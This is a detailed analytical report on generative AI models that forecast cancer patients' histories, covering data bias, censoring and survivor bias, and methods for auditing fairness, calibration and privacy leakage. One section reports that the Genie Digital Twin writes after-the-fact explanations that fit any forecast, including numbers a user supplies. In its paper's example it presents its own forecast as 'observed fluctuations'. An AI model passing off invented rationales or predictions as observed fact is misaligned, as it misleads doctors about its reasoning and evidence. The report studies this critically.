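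The racial gap in sequencing varies by cancer. A 2026 systematic review, *Are There Socio‐Demographic Inequalities*, cites an analysis of Flatiron data in which 48.1% of white patients and 38.5% of Black patients had sequencing. In colorectal cancer the rates were 51.6% and 41.8%, but in breast cancer they were nearly equal, at 23.7% and 22.9%. Black patients made up 12.9% of the people in this analysis but 10.6% of those with sequencing, so their share would be nearly a fifth smaller in a dataset limited to sequenced patients.

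Some patients also wait longer for genomic testing. *Trends and Disparities in the Use of Next Generation Sequencing* (Hage Chehade and Ozay, 2026) reports that the time to testing in metastatic colorectal cancer was 1.4 times as long for Black patients and for Hispanic patients. In advanced lung cancer, it was 1.6 times as long in the lowest socioeconomic group as in the highest, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Most patients with advanced cancer still not receiving genomic testing, study finds* (2026).

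Datasets of sequenced patients can be at least as diverse as the population, depending partly on which clinics take part. Tempus, an American company that sequences tumours, has a more racially diverse database than SEER, a US cancer registry. But its patients are younger and have more advanced cancer, according to *Comparison of demographics and clinical characteristics using real world data*. *Real-world prevalence of homologous recombination repair mutations in advanced prostate cancer* reports that 98% of the patients in its sample from the Flatiron and Foundation Medicine database already had metastases (tumours that have spread to other parts of the body) when they were tested. A model trained on these patients has little evidence about earlier stages of the disease.

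### Who gets a targeted drug after the test

Doctors test tumours to find mutations for which a targeted drug exists. Mahmud, Dwyer Orr and colleagues (2026), in *Biomarker testing patterns among patients newly diagnosed*, followed patients with metastatic cancer through these steps in a large Texas network of clinics from 2018 to 2022:

| | Lung | Prostate | Bladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with metastatic cancer | 7,383 | 4,985 | 888 |
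| Had a genetic test | 5,922 (80%) | 1,696 (34%) | 371 (42%) |
| Of these, had a treatable mutation | 1,729 (29%) | 418 (25%) | 53 (14%) |
| Of these, received a targeted drug | 927 (54%) | 61 (15%) | 20 (38%) |

The low figure for prostate cancer may partly reflect timing. Half of the patients with a treatable mutation took more than 581 days to start a targeted drug, so some probably started after the study ended.

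Racial differences can also arise after the test. *When actionable genomic findings do not translate into treatment in precision oncology* describes a study of 425 people with metastatic breast cancer. Treatable mutations were about equally common across racial and ethnic groups, but white patients were more likely to receive a matching drug. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for tumour subtype, insurance, other illnesses and distance from the treatment centre. A generative model trained on such records would give simulated patients from the other groups a matching drug less often, even if their tumours had the same mutations.

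Accurate data extraction does not remove these differences. In *Assessing Bias in LLM-Extracted Real-World Data*, Mbah, Ho and colleagues compared two Flatiron datasets on metastatic breast cancer, one extracted by language models and one by people. At any given time, Black patients were 11% less likely than white patients to get a biomarker test in the model-extracted dataset and 9% less likely in the human-extracted one. Black patients also had worse survival in both datasets. Mbah and colleagues conclude that the language models are fair, which is reasonable as a judgment of the extraction because it added little distortion. But a forecasting model trained on either dataset would still learn from unequal care.

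### Patients who had to survive until the test

Linking records to genetic tests also creates survivor bias, as recruitment did in UK Biobank, and makes cancer look less deadly than it is. Suppose 1,000 patients start treatment and 200 die within six months without being tested. Doctors then test 400 of the 800 survivors, and a quarter of both the tested and untested patients die in the next six months. The real first-year death rate is 40%, but it is only 25% in the database, which includes only tested patients.

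*Correlation Between Surrogate End Points and Overall Survival* acknowledges this problem in a dataset from four North American academic centres. The timing of the test can also depend on the patient's health. Kehl, Schrag and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessment of Temporal Selection Bias in Genomic Testing* that doctors may order a test because the cancer is getting worse, in which case patients enter the dataset at an unusually bad moment.

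The lung cancer data suggest that the effect is limited for most patients but potentially large for some. Of the patients who had sequencing, 84% had it before or within a week of starting their first treatment. The rest were followed for an average of 1,216 days, compared with 644 days for the early group. This is partly because more of the late group were diagnosed in earlier years, but they also had to live long enough to get the test.

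### How the Genie Digital Twin reads a history

In *TwinWeaver*, Makarov, Bordukova and colleagues (2026) used the Flatiron and Foundation Medicine database to build the Genie Digital Twin (GDT). The researchers work at Roche, its subsidiary Genentech and several universities and research centres. Their data cover 93,054 patients in 20 cancer categories. One category holds 19,339 patients with undetermined or multiple cancers, and the others range from 17,834 patients with non-small cell lung cancer to 201 with follicular lymphoma.

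TwinWeaver, the software behind GDT, turns each history into ordinary text:

1. It groups events by week and averages repeated measurements.
2. It writes out each visit, starting with a phrase such as "2 weeks later" and continuing with entries such as "drug pembrolizumab is 200".
3. If the text is too long, it drops some visits but always keeps the first, which often contains the original diagnosis.
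4. It repeats the latest genetic results, treatment and blood values at the end, because language models can overlook facts in the middle of a long text.
5. It adds questions, such as what the patient's platelet counts will be over the next 13 weeks, or whether the cancer will have progressed by week 52.

Makarov and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, a general-purpose language model with 8 billion parameters, on 2.49 million examples made this way. The text format can include any drug or mutation that has a name. But the software skips missing values, so the text does not show whether a doctor decided against a test or the result never reached the database.

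The researchers also removed blood values more than three standard deviations from the average from the forecasting targets. This removes typing errors, but it can also remove real values from medical emergencies. For a liver enzyme with an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 40, the filter would delete every value above 150, including those caused by a drug that damages the liver. In one of the paper's examples, GDT misses a steep rise in a liver enzyme in a patient with lymphoma, though one case is not enough to establish that the filter was the cause.

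### When a change of treatment counts as the end

Censoring means that observation ends before researchers can see whether an event happens. When asked about a future event, GDT answers that it occurred, that it did not occur, or that the patient was censored. Makarov and colleagues treat a change of treatment as censoring, so if a patient changes drugs in month 4 and dies in month 10, the correct answer to whether the patient died within a year is "censored".

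Ending observation when a patient changes drugs is reasonable for forecasting outcomes on the current treatment, because a new drug can change the course of the disease. But doctors often change drugs because the cancer has grown, so the patients who leave observation may be the sickest.

To calculate a patient's risk, Makarov and colleagues offer this formula:

risk = P(occurred) ÷ (P(occurred) + P(did not occur))

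They state that it gives the right risk if censoring is non-informative, meaning that patients who change treatment have the same underlying risk as those who do not. The table applies the formula to two invented groups of 100 patients, with all changes of treatment at six months:

| | Sicker patients change drugs | Changes are unrelated to health |
|---|---|---|
| Die in the first six months | 0 | 20 |
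| Change drugs at six months | 40 | 40 |
| Of these, die by the end of the year | 24 | 8 |
| Stay on the drug and die by the end of the year | 6 of 60 | 8 of 40 |
| Real one-year risk of death | 30% | 36% |
| Risk according to the formula | 6 ÷ (6 + 54) = 10% | 28 ÷ (28 + 32) = 47% |

In the first group, the formula misses most of the deaths because they happen after a change of drug. The 10% probably also underestimates the risk on the original drug, since the 40 patients whose cancer was growing are unlikely to have done better by staying on it.

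The second group meets the stated condition, but the formula is still wrong. It counts everyone who died in the first six months but leaves out 40 of the 80 people who survived that period. The standard Kaplan–Meier method avoids this error by multiplying the survival rates of the two periods. This gives 64% survival (0.8 × 0.8), so the correct risk is 36%.

The direction of the error in real data is hard to predict. Some patients are too frail for another drug and die without changing treatment, which would push the estimate up.

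Censoring can also distort the ranking of patients, because GDT ranks them only by their probability of "occurred". Suppose a patient with a fast-growing tumour has a 70% chance of "censored" and a 20% chance of "occurred", while a stable patient has a 10% chance of "censored" and a 25% chance of "occurred". GDT would rank the stable patient as more likely to die. The accuracy measure used to evaluate GDT gives extra weight to patients who stay under observation, but it calculates the weights from an average censoring rate, so it does not correct for sicker patients leaving more often.

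### Better rankings, except for metastasis

The C-index is the chance that a model ranks two patients in the order they have the event. As with the AUC, random guessing scores 0.5. For blood tests, Makarov and colleagues divide the model's error by the error from repeating the last measured value, so lower is better.

| Task | GDT | Strongest other method |
|---|---|---|
| Death, progression and change of treatment (C-index) | 0.703 | 0.662 |
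| New metastasis (C-index) | 0.502 | 0.563 |
| Death and progression in two clinical trials (C-index) | 0.672 | 0.648 |
| Blood tests (relative error) | 0.867 | 0.966 |

GDT's lead of 0.703 over 0.662 probably overstates the benefit of its design, because GDT was trained on 82,753 patients and the other method, a random survival forest, on 2,000. For blood tests, GDT still did better than the other methods when the researchers trained it on the same 2,000 patients, but they report no such comparison for death or progression. GDT's lead was smaller in the clinical trials, where all the models were trained on the same trial data, although GDT still had the advantage of its earlier training on the large database.

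For metastasis, GDT did no better than guessing. Makarov and colleagues suggest that the data were too limited, since only three cancers (non-small cell lung cancer, breast cancer and melanoma) had enough information for this test. But those three include 33,686 patients, so a shortage of patients is unlikely to explain the result. A shortage of events is more plausible, because many sequenced patients already have metastases. Censoring may add to the problem, since a new metastasis often prompts a change of treatment, and the model can learn from the metastasis only if it is recorded with a date before that change.

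Makarov and colleagues acknowledge that GDT's probabilities need better calibration. One cause may be that they average the log-probability over the tokens in each answer, which flattens the differences between answers. If the three answers had probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% and each was four tokens long, this method would turn them into 46%, 30% and 23%. The order stays the same, but a doctor who read 46% as the patient's risk would be badly misled.

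### Explanations written after the forecast

Makarov and colleagues also trained a version of GDT that explains its forecasts. It covers only lung cancer patients and their neutrophils, white blood cells that fight infection. The training had three stages:

1. A larger language model, Qwen3 Next 80B, received each patient's history together with the neutrophil counts measured afterwards, and wrote an explanation of those counts.
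2. GDT learned from these examples to write a forecast followed by an explanation.
3. Further training rewarded GDT for accurate forecasts, without checking the explanations.

The teacher model already had the answer, so it could generate reasons to fit. It could attribute a fall in a patient's count to chemotherapy suppressing the bone marrow, or a rise to the marrow recovering. GDT thus learned to write as if explaining a known result, although its own forecasts are uncertain.

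The explanation also cannot have led to the forecast it accompanies, because GDT writes the forecast first, according to the paper's appendix. Yet the explanation is described in the main text as a "functional intermediate representation", which suggests a step on the way to the forecast. According to the appendix, users can also supply their own forecast and ask for several possible explanations. Since GDT can justify a number the user chose, its explanations are possible causes, which need not be the grounds for its own forecasts.

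The paper's example is a 52-year-old man whose last neutrophil count was 4.4. GDT forecasts counts of 3.4, 4.6, 4.8, 4.6 and 3.9, then describes these as "observed fluctuations" and attributes them to the immune system's response to treatment. This is a hallucination because the model presents its own forecast as fact. It may have learned to do this from the teacher, for which the later counts were actual observations. The man's earlier counts had ranged from 3.5 to 5.2, so changes of this size may not need a special explanation.

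Makarov and colleagues found that GDT's explanations fit medical knowledge. The explanations mentioned bone marrow suppression mostly for patients on chemotherapy, and the forecasts were lower when it was mentioned. This shows that the explanations are plausible and match the forecasts, but explanations written to justify the forecasts would also match them.

The explanations may still include some of the facts that influenced the forecast, because the same network produces both. One could check by deleting a mutation mentioned in an explanation and seeing whether the forecast changes, but the researchers do not report such a test. They describe the explanations as a way to generate hypotheses, which is fair. Adding explanations made the forecasts slightly worse, raising the relative error from 0.828 to 0.862.

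### No test of hallucination or inherited bias

The paper's impact statement warns of hallucination and of biases inherited from real-world data. It calls the framework a research tool that needs prospective validation before clinical use. The closest thing to a hallucination test in the appendices checks the format of GDT's answers. GDT made no format errors, so software could read every answer, but an impossible blood value in the right format would also pass this check. The researchers did not count false statements in the explanations.

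The researchers also compared GDT's results across cancers, but not by sex, age, race or insurance. The table of patient characteristics gives the average birth year and the share of women for each cancer, but does not mention race. The paper does not describe any correction for the fact that patients had to survive until their genetic test to be included, or any evaluation of GDT on patients who never had a genetic test. Comparisons by sex and age would be easy to add, since the researchers have both for the 4,999 test patients. Evaluating GDT on patients without a genetic test would need new data, because the database contains no such patients.

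### New drugs and old records

Lung cancer treatment has changed quickly. At the start of 2011, the only targeted drugs available were for mutations in the EGFR gene. Brnabic and colleagues list when drugs for other genes became available in the United States: ALK in August 2011, ROS1 in 2016, BRAF in 2017, NTRK in 2018, MET and RET in 2020, and KRAS in 2021. In their data, which end in November 2021, 45% of patients were diagnosed before the ROS1 drugs became available and only 2% after the first KRAS drug did. A model trained on all these patients would learn mostly from care that is now out of date.

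Models with a fixed list of codes may also have no code for a new drug. Makarov and colleagues tested CLMBR-T, an older model trained on data from 2.5 million patients. Its vocabulary covered only 11 of the 283 treatments in their dataset. They suggest this may explain its weaker results.

GDT can process the name of any drug, but it needs evidence about what the drug does. For a drug that appeared after its training, its predictions would have to rely on the name and on similar treatments. The name could mislead, because many targeted cancer drugs have names ending in "-tinib" but act on different mutations and have different side effects.

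GDT may also have trouble telling earlier patients from recent ones. The paper's sample history gives the patient's age and the number of weeks between visits, but no calendar year. Suppose 40% of patients with a certain cancer survived for two years in 2013 and 60% do now, thanks to a drug that doctors give after the first treatment fails. If half the training patients come from each period and their histories look alike at the start, the model will forecast a 50% chance of two-year survival for a new patient. Comet's histories, by contrast, begin with a token for the period in which the record starts.

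Testing on randomly chosen patients does not reveal this problem, because those patients come from the same years as the training patients. Makarov and colleagues split their data by patient and did not set aside the most recent years for testing.

Old data can be the right choice for some purposes. In *FROM REAL-WORLD DATA (RWD) TO DIGITAL TWINS*, Griffith, Manfredonia and colleagues trained four Flatiron models on lung cancer patients who started chemotherapy between 2011 and 2016, years chosen to match the period when trials used chemotherapy. The models predicted a median survival of 9 to 10 months, close to the observed 10. Such models could help researchers estimate how patients in a trial from that period would have done on chemotherapy, but they are of little use for predicting how a patient who starts a newer treatment today will do.

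### What Tempus, ConcertAI and Flatiron disclose

Three American companies with large cancer datasets have published results for their models, but few comparisons between demographic groups:

| Company and model | Main result | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Tempus, model of patient outcomes | C-index of 0.802 for survival on one lung cancer drug | Patients with certain mutations or without spread to the brain or spinal cord |
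| ConcertAI, model for four cancers | AUC of 0.84 to 0.86 for death | Types of cancer |
| Flatiron, four survival models for lung cancer | C-index of 0.66 to 0.70 | "Clinically-important" groups, without separate figures |
| Flatiron, language model that finds breast cancer diagnoses in notes | Small differences in accuracy | Race, ethnicity and age |

These scores do not show which model is best, because the patients and tasks differ.

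The Tempus result comes from a company announcement, Tempus (2026), about patients with EGFR mutations who took osimertinib. All of them had a genetic test and received the matching drug, so the result does not apply to people who missed either step. The announcement does not state whether their records were among the 2.5 million used for training, and any overlap could have inflated the score. Tempus' *oFM*, a product page, advertises digital twins that predict how a patient would do on standard and experimental treatments. Neither source gives results by race, age or insurance.

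ConcertAI's *Developing a pan-cancer foundation model for digital patient representation and clinical prediction* describes a model trained on data from 109,414 patients. The model accurately predicted which patients would get common biomarker tests, with F1 scores of at least 0.95. Its scores for rarely used tests were much lower, at about 0.20 to 0.30. ConcertAI attributes this to sparse data that vary by clinic. Predicting who gets a test means predicting what doctors do, so the model may also have learned which patients doctors tend to overlook. ConcertAI could check this by comparing predicted and actual testing rates in each racial and insurance group, but the summary doesn't include that comparison.

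Flatiron discloses the most, though mainly about extracting data from notes. Estevez, Mbah and Sheikh (2025) found in *Fairness by design* that a language model missed a larger share of breast cancer diagnoses in patients aged 75 and over than in those aged 50 to 64. Missing more diagnoses in older patients could reduce their numbers in a dataset. The model also missed a smaller share of diagnoses in Black patients than in white patients.

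Griffith and colleagues checked the calibration of the four survival models in several groups and report that the results were "robust across subgroups". Their abstract does not list the groups or include a figure for any of them, so readers cannot tell from it whether the forecasts are equally reliable for Black and white patients.

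## How can a model be audited before anyone relies on its output?

Researchers audit a generative patient model by comparing its forecasts with what happened to patients outside its training data. Good average performance can hide failures for rare diseases, at some hospitals or in one group of patients. Small groups are the hardest to check, and even a large audit can mislead if the recorded outcomes are wrong.

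In January 2026, Suhana Bedi, Jason Fries and Nigam Shah of Stanford University proposed in *Nature Medicine* that developers report five checks: results for common and rare events, calibration, the share of simulated futures that reach their end date, reliance on administrative shortcuts, and results in different populations. In a summary for Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), they explain that treating simulated frequencies as real risks could lead doctors to overtreat low-risk patients or miss high-risk ones. In the abstract of their paper on Curiosity-0826-4B, Nagarathnam and colleagues, including Shah, list all of these checks except the one for shortcuts as work still to be done.

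The five checks concern forecasts. Checking whether generated records are medically possible and whether simulated drugs have the right effects requires separate tests for each.

### Common and rare events

Auditors can group outcomes by how many patients have them and report results separately for each group. Otherwise, common outcomes dominate the average. If a model correctly predicts 70% of 900 common outcomes and 10% of 100 rare ones, its overall score is 64%, and no one could tell from that number how poorly it predicts the rare ones.

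Simulation can work particularly poorly for rare outcomes. *EveryQuery* (2026) compares a model that simulates futures with one that users prompt with a specific prediction task. In a dataset of longer-term care, the simulating model's AUC tended to be lower for rarer outcomes (a correlation of 0.45 between AUC and frequency). In MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database, its AUC had no clear relation to frequency. The prompted model did better on rarer outcomes in all three datasets tested.

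A model with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms when the event it predicts is rare. Suppose an event affects one patient in 1,000, and an alert catches 90% of these patients but flags 10% of the others. Among 100,000 patients, the alert correctly flags 90 patients and falsely flags 9,990, so fewer than 1% of the flagged patients have the event.

Auditors should also separate new diagnoses from repeated ones, because a model can score well by copying a diabetes code from one visit to the next. The model in *Risk Horizons* (2026) found 64.6% of the repeated diagnoses in MIMIC-IV but only 8.4% of the new ones. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026) proposes an "on-time ratio", the share of a model's correct predictions of a disease made no later than the disease's first recorded onset. If a model correctly predicts diabetes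 100 times, but 85 of those predictions come after the first recorded onset, the ratio is 15%.

Sorting by frequency cannot make up for a lack of cases. An outcome that affects one patient in 10,000 will occur about ten times in a test set of 100,000 patients. For the intensive care model TWICE, Lyu and colleagues left out any outcome with fewer than 50 cases in their validation data. This avoids meaningless figures but leaves the rarest events untested. The frequencies also come from the records, so a disease that doctors often overlook will seem rarer than it is.

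### Calibration

To check calibration, auditors group patients by predicted risk and compare the average prediction in each group with the share of patients who had the event. Akagi and colleagues did this with ten risk bands for their Tokyo simulations and found a close match.

Simulating too few futures per patient can distort this comparison. If every patient has a real risk of 10% and the model's own probability is also 10%, then with 100 futures per patient, chance alone will give some patients an estimate of 16% and others 4%. Those with an estimate of 16% will still have the event only 10% of the time, so the forecasts will look too extreme even though the model's probabilities are right. Auditors can test for this by running more futures and checking whether the gap between estimated and observed rates shrinks.

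A forecast can be well calibrated and still not be useful. A model that gave every patient the average risk would be perfectly calibrated, but it could not help a doctor decide whom to treat.

### Unfinished futures

The share of simulated futures that reach the end date depends on the length of the forecast and the limit on steps. In the Tokyo simulations, which covered seven days and allowed 7,000 steps, only two of 26.5 million futures failed to finish. Comet's one-year forecasts had a limit of 2,000 tokens, which very ill patients are the most likely to reach, so auditors should report completion rates for these patients separately.

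In tests of complications among patients with diabetes, high blood pressure or high cholesterol, Waxler and colleagues discarded the futures that stopped before the end date. Here is how that could distort a risk:

| | Futures | With the complication |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet futures, which finish | 80 | 8 |
| Eventful futures, which break off | 20 | 15 |
| All futures | 100 | 23 |

The model's risk is 23%, but after discarding the unfinished futures it appears to be 10% (8 of 80).

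Auditors can bound this error without knowing how the unfinished futures would have ended. If 60 of 100 futures contain a readmission and 10 others stop too early to tell, the risk must be between 60% and 70%. A wide range shows that the token limit is too low for that patient.

The results of an audit at one token limit may not hold at another. For TWICE, generating more and longer futures improved the AUC more than using a model 6.8 times as large, though it took four to five times as much computation. Lyu and colleagues therefore treat the token limit as part of the forecasting method.

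A model can easily reach the end date by generating the long empty gaps it learned from incomplete records, so a high completion rate does not show that the generated futures are accurate.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a clue that predicts an outcome because of how staff document care, not because of the patient's condition. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) describes a language model that used hospital notes to predict discharge. The researchers had filtered the notes by time to keep out information from the future. They then used SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction, and found that "discharge" and its abbreviation "dc" were among the strongest contributors.

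These words can appear before the patient leaves because staff plan discharges in advance. If a doctor has already written "discharge tomorrow", predicting discharge adds nothing. After the researchers masked such words and retrained the model, it made fewer overconfident false predictions of discharge. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) reports a similar shortcut in another model. After masking, that model relied more on descriptions of pain, symptoms and how well patients could function.

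Models that read codes can have the same problem if a code is dated before the information it records was known. Comet's software placed diagnoses at the start of a stay or a day, so checking the dates of codes is especially relevant to it. TWICE's software places diagnoses from a hospital stay at discharge. The newer Curiosity model has separate entries for when staff take a blood sample and when the result arrives, which prevents the model from using the result too early.

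Auditors can test a code model by hiding one kind of entry and repeating the forecast. If the AUC for a cancer falls from 0.85 to 0.65 when they hide scan orders, the model was relying heavily on doctors' existing suspicions. Such a model may be acceptable for planning scanner capacity, but it is of little use for finding cancers that nobody suspects.

The check can miss shortcuts that the auditors do not think to look for. For example, masking the word "discharge" will not remove a note that the patient's daughter is coming at noon with the car, which also suggests that the patient is going home. Auditors also should not remove every trace of doctors' decisions, since some are useful for forecasting.

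### Different populations

Auditors can test the unchanged model on patients who differ from those in its training data, such as patients in another country. They should report calibration as well as the AUC, because a model can rank patients well by risk and still estimate their risks inaccurately.

Testing on later patients from the same hospital, as Akagi and colleagues did, is a weaker test than using patients from another hospital. It can reveal changes over time, but the patients come from the same city and the doctors work in the same hospital. For Curiosity, data from a new American hospital that uses Epic's software would also be a fairly mild test. Data from a country with different insurance, treatment habits and codes would be a harder one.

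Unfamiliar codes can cause failures unrelated to medicine. *LLM Embeddings Match EHR Foundation Models* reports on a 2026 study that compared a specialised model with general language models, which read each code's written description. The language models had a modest advantage in an outside group of patients, where some codes were missing from the specialised model's fixed list.

A poor result at a new hospital does not show what caused it. If a model predicts a readmission rate of 10% and the hospital's actual rate is 15%, its patients may be sicker, or its doctors may admit people more readily. A good result is weaker evidence than it seems if the new hospital overlooks the same illnesses as the original one.

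### A subgroup calibration audit with numbers

Any of these results can hide a difference between groups of patients. Consider 10,000 test patients to whom a model gave a risk of about 20%:

| | Patients | Expected events | Actual events | Actual ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9,500 | 1,900 | 1,860 | 0.98 |
| Group B | 500 | 100 | 140 | 1.40 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1.00 |

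The overall result is perfect, and the result for Group A is close to it. But the observed risk in Group B is 28%, not the predicted 20%. If the hospital offers home visits to patients with a predicted risk above 25%, it will exclude all of Group B, although the group's average observed risk is above the threshold.

The audit can detect this only if Group B is large enough. The approximate margin of error for an observed risk p among n patients is

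1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With the same observed risk of 28%, the uncertainty depends on the number of patients as follows:

| Patients in Group B | Events | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,400 | 27% to 29% |
| 500 | 140 | 24% to 32% |
| 50 | 14 | 16% to 40% |

With 50 patients, the result is compatible with both a perfect forecast and a real risk twice the forecast. The audit needs a little over 200 Group B patients in this risk band alone to have an 80% chance of detecting an error of this size. A group of 500 spread evenly over ten bands has only 50 in each.

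Testing many groups can produce false alarms. If a model is equally accurate for everyone and auditors test 100 groups at the usual 5% significance level, about five groups will seem to have a fault by chance.

Some differences in performance between patient groups are large enough to find easily. Nagarathnam and colleagues found that Curiosity's AUC for sickle cell crisis, a painful complication of an inherited blood disease, was 0.82 to 0.85 in children and 0.915 in adults. For asthma, the results were similar in both groups. None of these figures measures calibration.

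### KAISEN: what an audit can detect

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an audit procedure on artificial patients so that they could build in an unfairness and see whether the audit found it. They generated groups of 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases and compared the patients on 15 traits, including race, sex, age, income, education, insurance, housing, food security, language and neighbourhood deprivation. The prediction models received clinical measures that varied with these traits, but not the traits themselves.

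KAISEN measures the gap between two groups as the difference in their true positive rates or in their false positive rates, whichever is larger. It then uses a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the gap:

1. Find the largest gap between any two groups, for example between two kinds of insurance.
2. Shuffle the insurance labels at random among patients with the same outcome, which breaks any link between insurance and the model's errors.
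3. Measure the largest gap again, and repeat the shuffle 5,000 times.
4. Count how often a shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one.

If only 50 of the 5,000 shuffles produce such a gap, chance is an unlikely explanation (p ≈ 0.01). Small groups produce large gaps by chance more often, and the shuffles account for this. The procedure also corrects for the number of comparisons (240 for 16 diseases and 15 traits).

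Roy and colleagues also estimated the smallest gap that the audit could reliably detect for each trait. With their assumptions, it is about

1.8 ÷ √(number of patients with the disease in the smallest group)

These are some of the results, averaged over the 16 diseases:

| Trait | Largest gap | Smallest detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood deprivation | 0.54 | 0.67 | 16 |
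| Insurance | 0.51 | 0.29 | 16 |
| Race | 0.27 | 0.60 | 11 |
| Food security | 0.19 | 0.16 | 16 |
| Age | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Sex | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0 |

The gap between racial groups was larger than the gap between food security groups, but it was significant for fewer diseases because the smallest racial group contained only about nine patients with the disease. The audit could easily have missed a gap of 0.11, so the lack of a significant gap for age does not show that the model was equally accurate at all ages.

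The detectable gap is only a rough guide. Neighbourhood deprivation was statistically significant for every disease, although its gap was below the supposed limit. This is probably because the formula counts only patients with the disease, while the test also uses false positive rates, which are calculated from the larger group of patients without it.

By the same formula, detecting a gap of 0.05 would take about 1,300 patients with the disease in the smallest group, or nearly 8,000 people in that group if 17% have the disease. Groups defined by combinations of traits fall much further short of this size. The largest gap, 0.70, was between combinations of race and insurance, but the smallest combination had about three patients with the disease, and Roy and colleagues did not test the gap for significance.

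To find the cause of a gap, KAISEN changes the clinical measures that may stand in for group membership. This worked in all 144 controlled cases. But when the researchers had it change the wrong measures, it missed all 48 cases in which the model was at fault, and nothing in its output indicated a problem.

Corrections to a model also need to be audited. Recalibrating the predicted risks separately for each group made them more accurate, but it narrowed the gap in error rates between groups in only 19 of 48 runs. Choosing a separate risk threshold for each group narrowed the gap in all 48.

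The sizes of the gaps reflect how the researchers generated the artificial patients. The study provides evidence about the audit procedure but not about bias in real hospitals.

### Using records without a confirmed outcome

Auditors often have forecasts for thousands of patients but reliable outcomes for only a few hundred, because a doctor has to read each file. A single discharge summary can take up to ten minutes. Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, describe a way to get more precision from the same number of labelled files:

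1. Choose patients at random and have doctors determine who has the disease.
2. Within each group, use these patients to fit a simple model that estimates the chance of disease from the audited model's score and from traits such as age and insurance.
3. Use the simple model to estimate this chance for all the unlabelled patients.
4. Calculate the audited model's error rates from the estimates.

For example, if the chances add up to 100 across all the unlabelled patients in Group B and to 60 among those the audited model flags, the estimated true positive rate is 60%.

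Gao and Gronsbell used the method to audit a model that identifies depression from discharge summaries. With 872 labelled patients and 28,766 unlabelled ones, they compared white patients with all others and found no significant difference. The method reduced the variance of the estimated gaps by at least 43.5%, so an ordinary audit would have needed about 1,540 labelled patients for the same precision. Reading the extra files at ten minutes each would take more than 100 hours.

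This gain is useful but does not solve the problem for very small groups. A 43.5% reduction in variance makes a confidence interval about a quarter narrower, so a margin of 12 percentage points would shrink to 9. In a simulation with only 100 labelled patients, about 40 of them in the smaller group, the intervals became less reliable.

The labelled patients must be a random sample, either of all patients or within each group. If auditors use only patients whom doctors had already tested for depression, the simple model will learn from people suspected of having it, and its estimates for everyone else may be wrong.

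Filling in outcomes can also create false confidence. In one simulation where an older method's assumption did not hold, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time with 400 labelled patients, and less than 40% of the time with 1,000. The extra labels narrowed the interval around the wrong value. Gao and Gronsbell designed their method to remain accurate in large samples even if the simple model is wrong.

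### Copied patients

Synthetic data can look realistic because the generator has copied real patients. Removing names does not fully protect these patients, since a rare disease and an unusual series of operations may be enough to identify someone.

*Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal, 2026) reviewed four generators whose developers had all tested whether an attacker could work out who was in the training data. Each developer used a different procedure, which makes the results hard to compare, and reported an average, which can hide the patients most at risk. If an attack succeeds every time for 10 patients and half the time for 9,990 others, its average success rate is 50.05%, about the same as guessing.

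Copying is also difficult to tell from good forecasting. Many people with a broken hip have an X-ray, an operation and physiotherapy in that order, so a model can generate a real patient's sequence without memorising it. In a paper from November 2026, Stibbe and colleagues address this by adding a "canary" to each record, a random label unrelated to the patient's health. Half the records get one label and half get another. After training, the auditors give the model a patient's record and see which label it predicts. The model can do better than chance only if it has memorised which label belongs to which patient.

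In one experiment, the model systematically recovered the labels of its 1,000 training patients but did no better than chance for 28,560 patients outside the training data. It could also reproduce long stretches of the training patients' medical events almost perfectly when given enough of their earlier history.

The researchers deliberately overfitted this model by training a network meant for about 230,000 patients on only 1,000 and continuing far longer than normal. The experiment shows that the audit can detect extensive memorisation, but it does not estimate the risk in normally trained models. Recovering a random label also does not prove that someone could extract a patient's diagnoses. Because the labels must be added before training, outsiders cannot use the method on a finished model.

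Knolle, Menten and colleagues found that privacy risk also varies between patients (*Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, *Nature*, August 2026). For each of several medical datasets, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, then tried to work out from a model's confidence whether a particular patient had been in its training data. The average success rate was often close to chance, but for some patients the attack almost always worked.

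Small groups tended to be more exposed. In a set of emergency department records, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole dataset, and Black patients were 31% more common. An attacker who learns that someone's record was in the training data can also learn of an illness, for example if the data included only cancer patients.

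Knolle and colleagues tested the attack on models that make diagnoses and similar predictions. They expect it to work on generative models with little change, but they did not test this. If they are right, some of the groups too small for a precise accuracy audit may also face the greatest privacy risk.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

A forecasting audit depends on accurate outcomes, but these usually come from the same kind of record that the model learned from. If doctors record only 60% of a group's cases, a model that predicts the recorded cases perfectly will pass the audit. The rules for labelling outcomes can add more errors. The tests of TWICE counted a patient who left intensive care before the forecast period ended as not having had certain events, because staff there would no longer have recorded them.

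Chart review is the most accessible independent check. Doctors who do not know the model's forecast read a random sample of files and decide who had the disease. The sample must include patients without a diagnosis code, because checking only those with a code would reveal false diagnoses but no missing ones.

Suppose a model predicts a disease in 6% of 1,000 patients, and the records show 60 cases among the 1,000. The model looks perfectly calibrated. Doctors then read the files of 300 of the other 940 patients and find 13 more cases. This suggests about 41 missed cases among the 940, so the real rate is about 10%. Allowing for sampling error, it is probably between 8% and 12%, well above the predicted 6%. At ten minutes per file, the review takes 50 hours.

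However, reviewers can find only what someone wrote down. A stroke treated at another hospital may be missing from the notes as well as the codes, and a false statement in an AI-written note may mislead reviewers too. Having two doctors read the same files at least shows how much the result depends on judgement.

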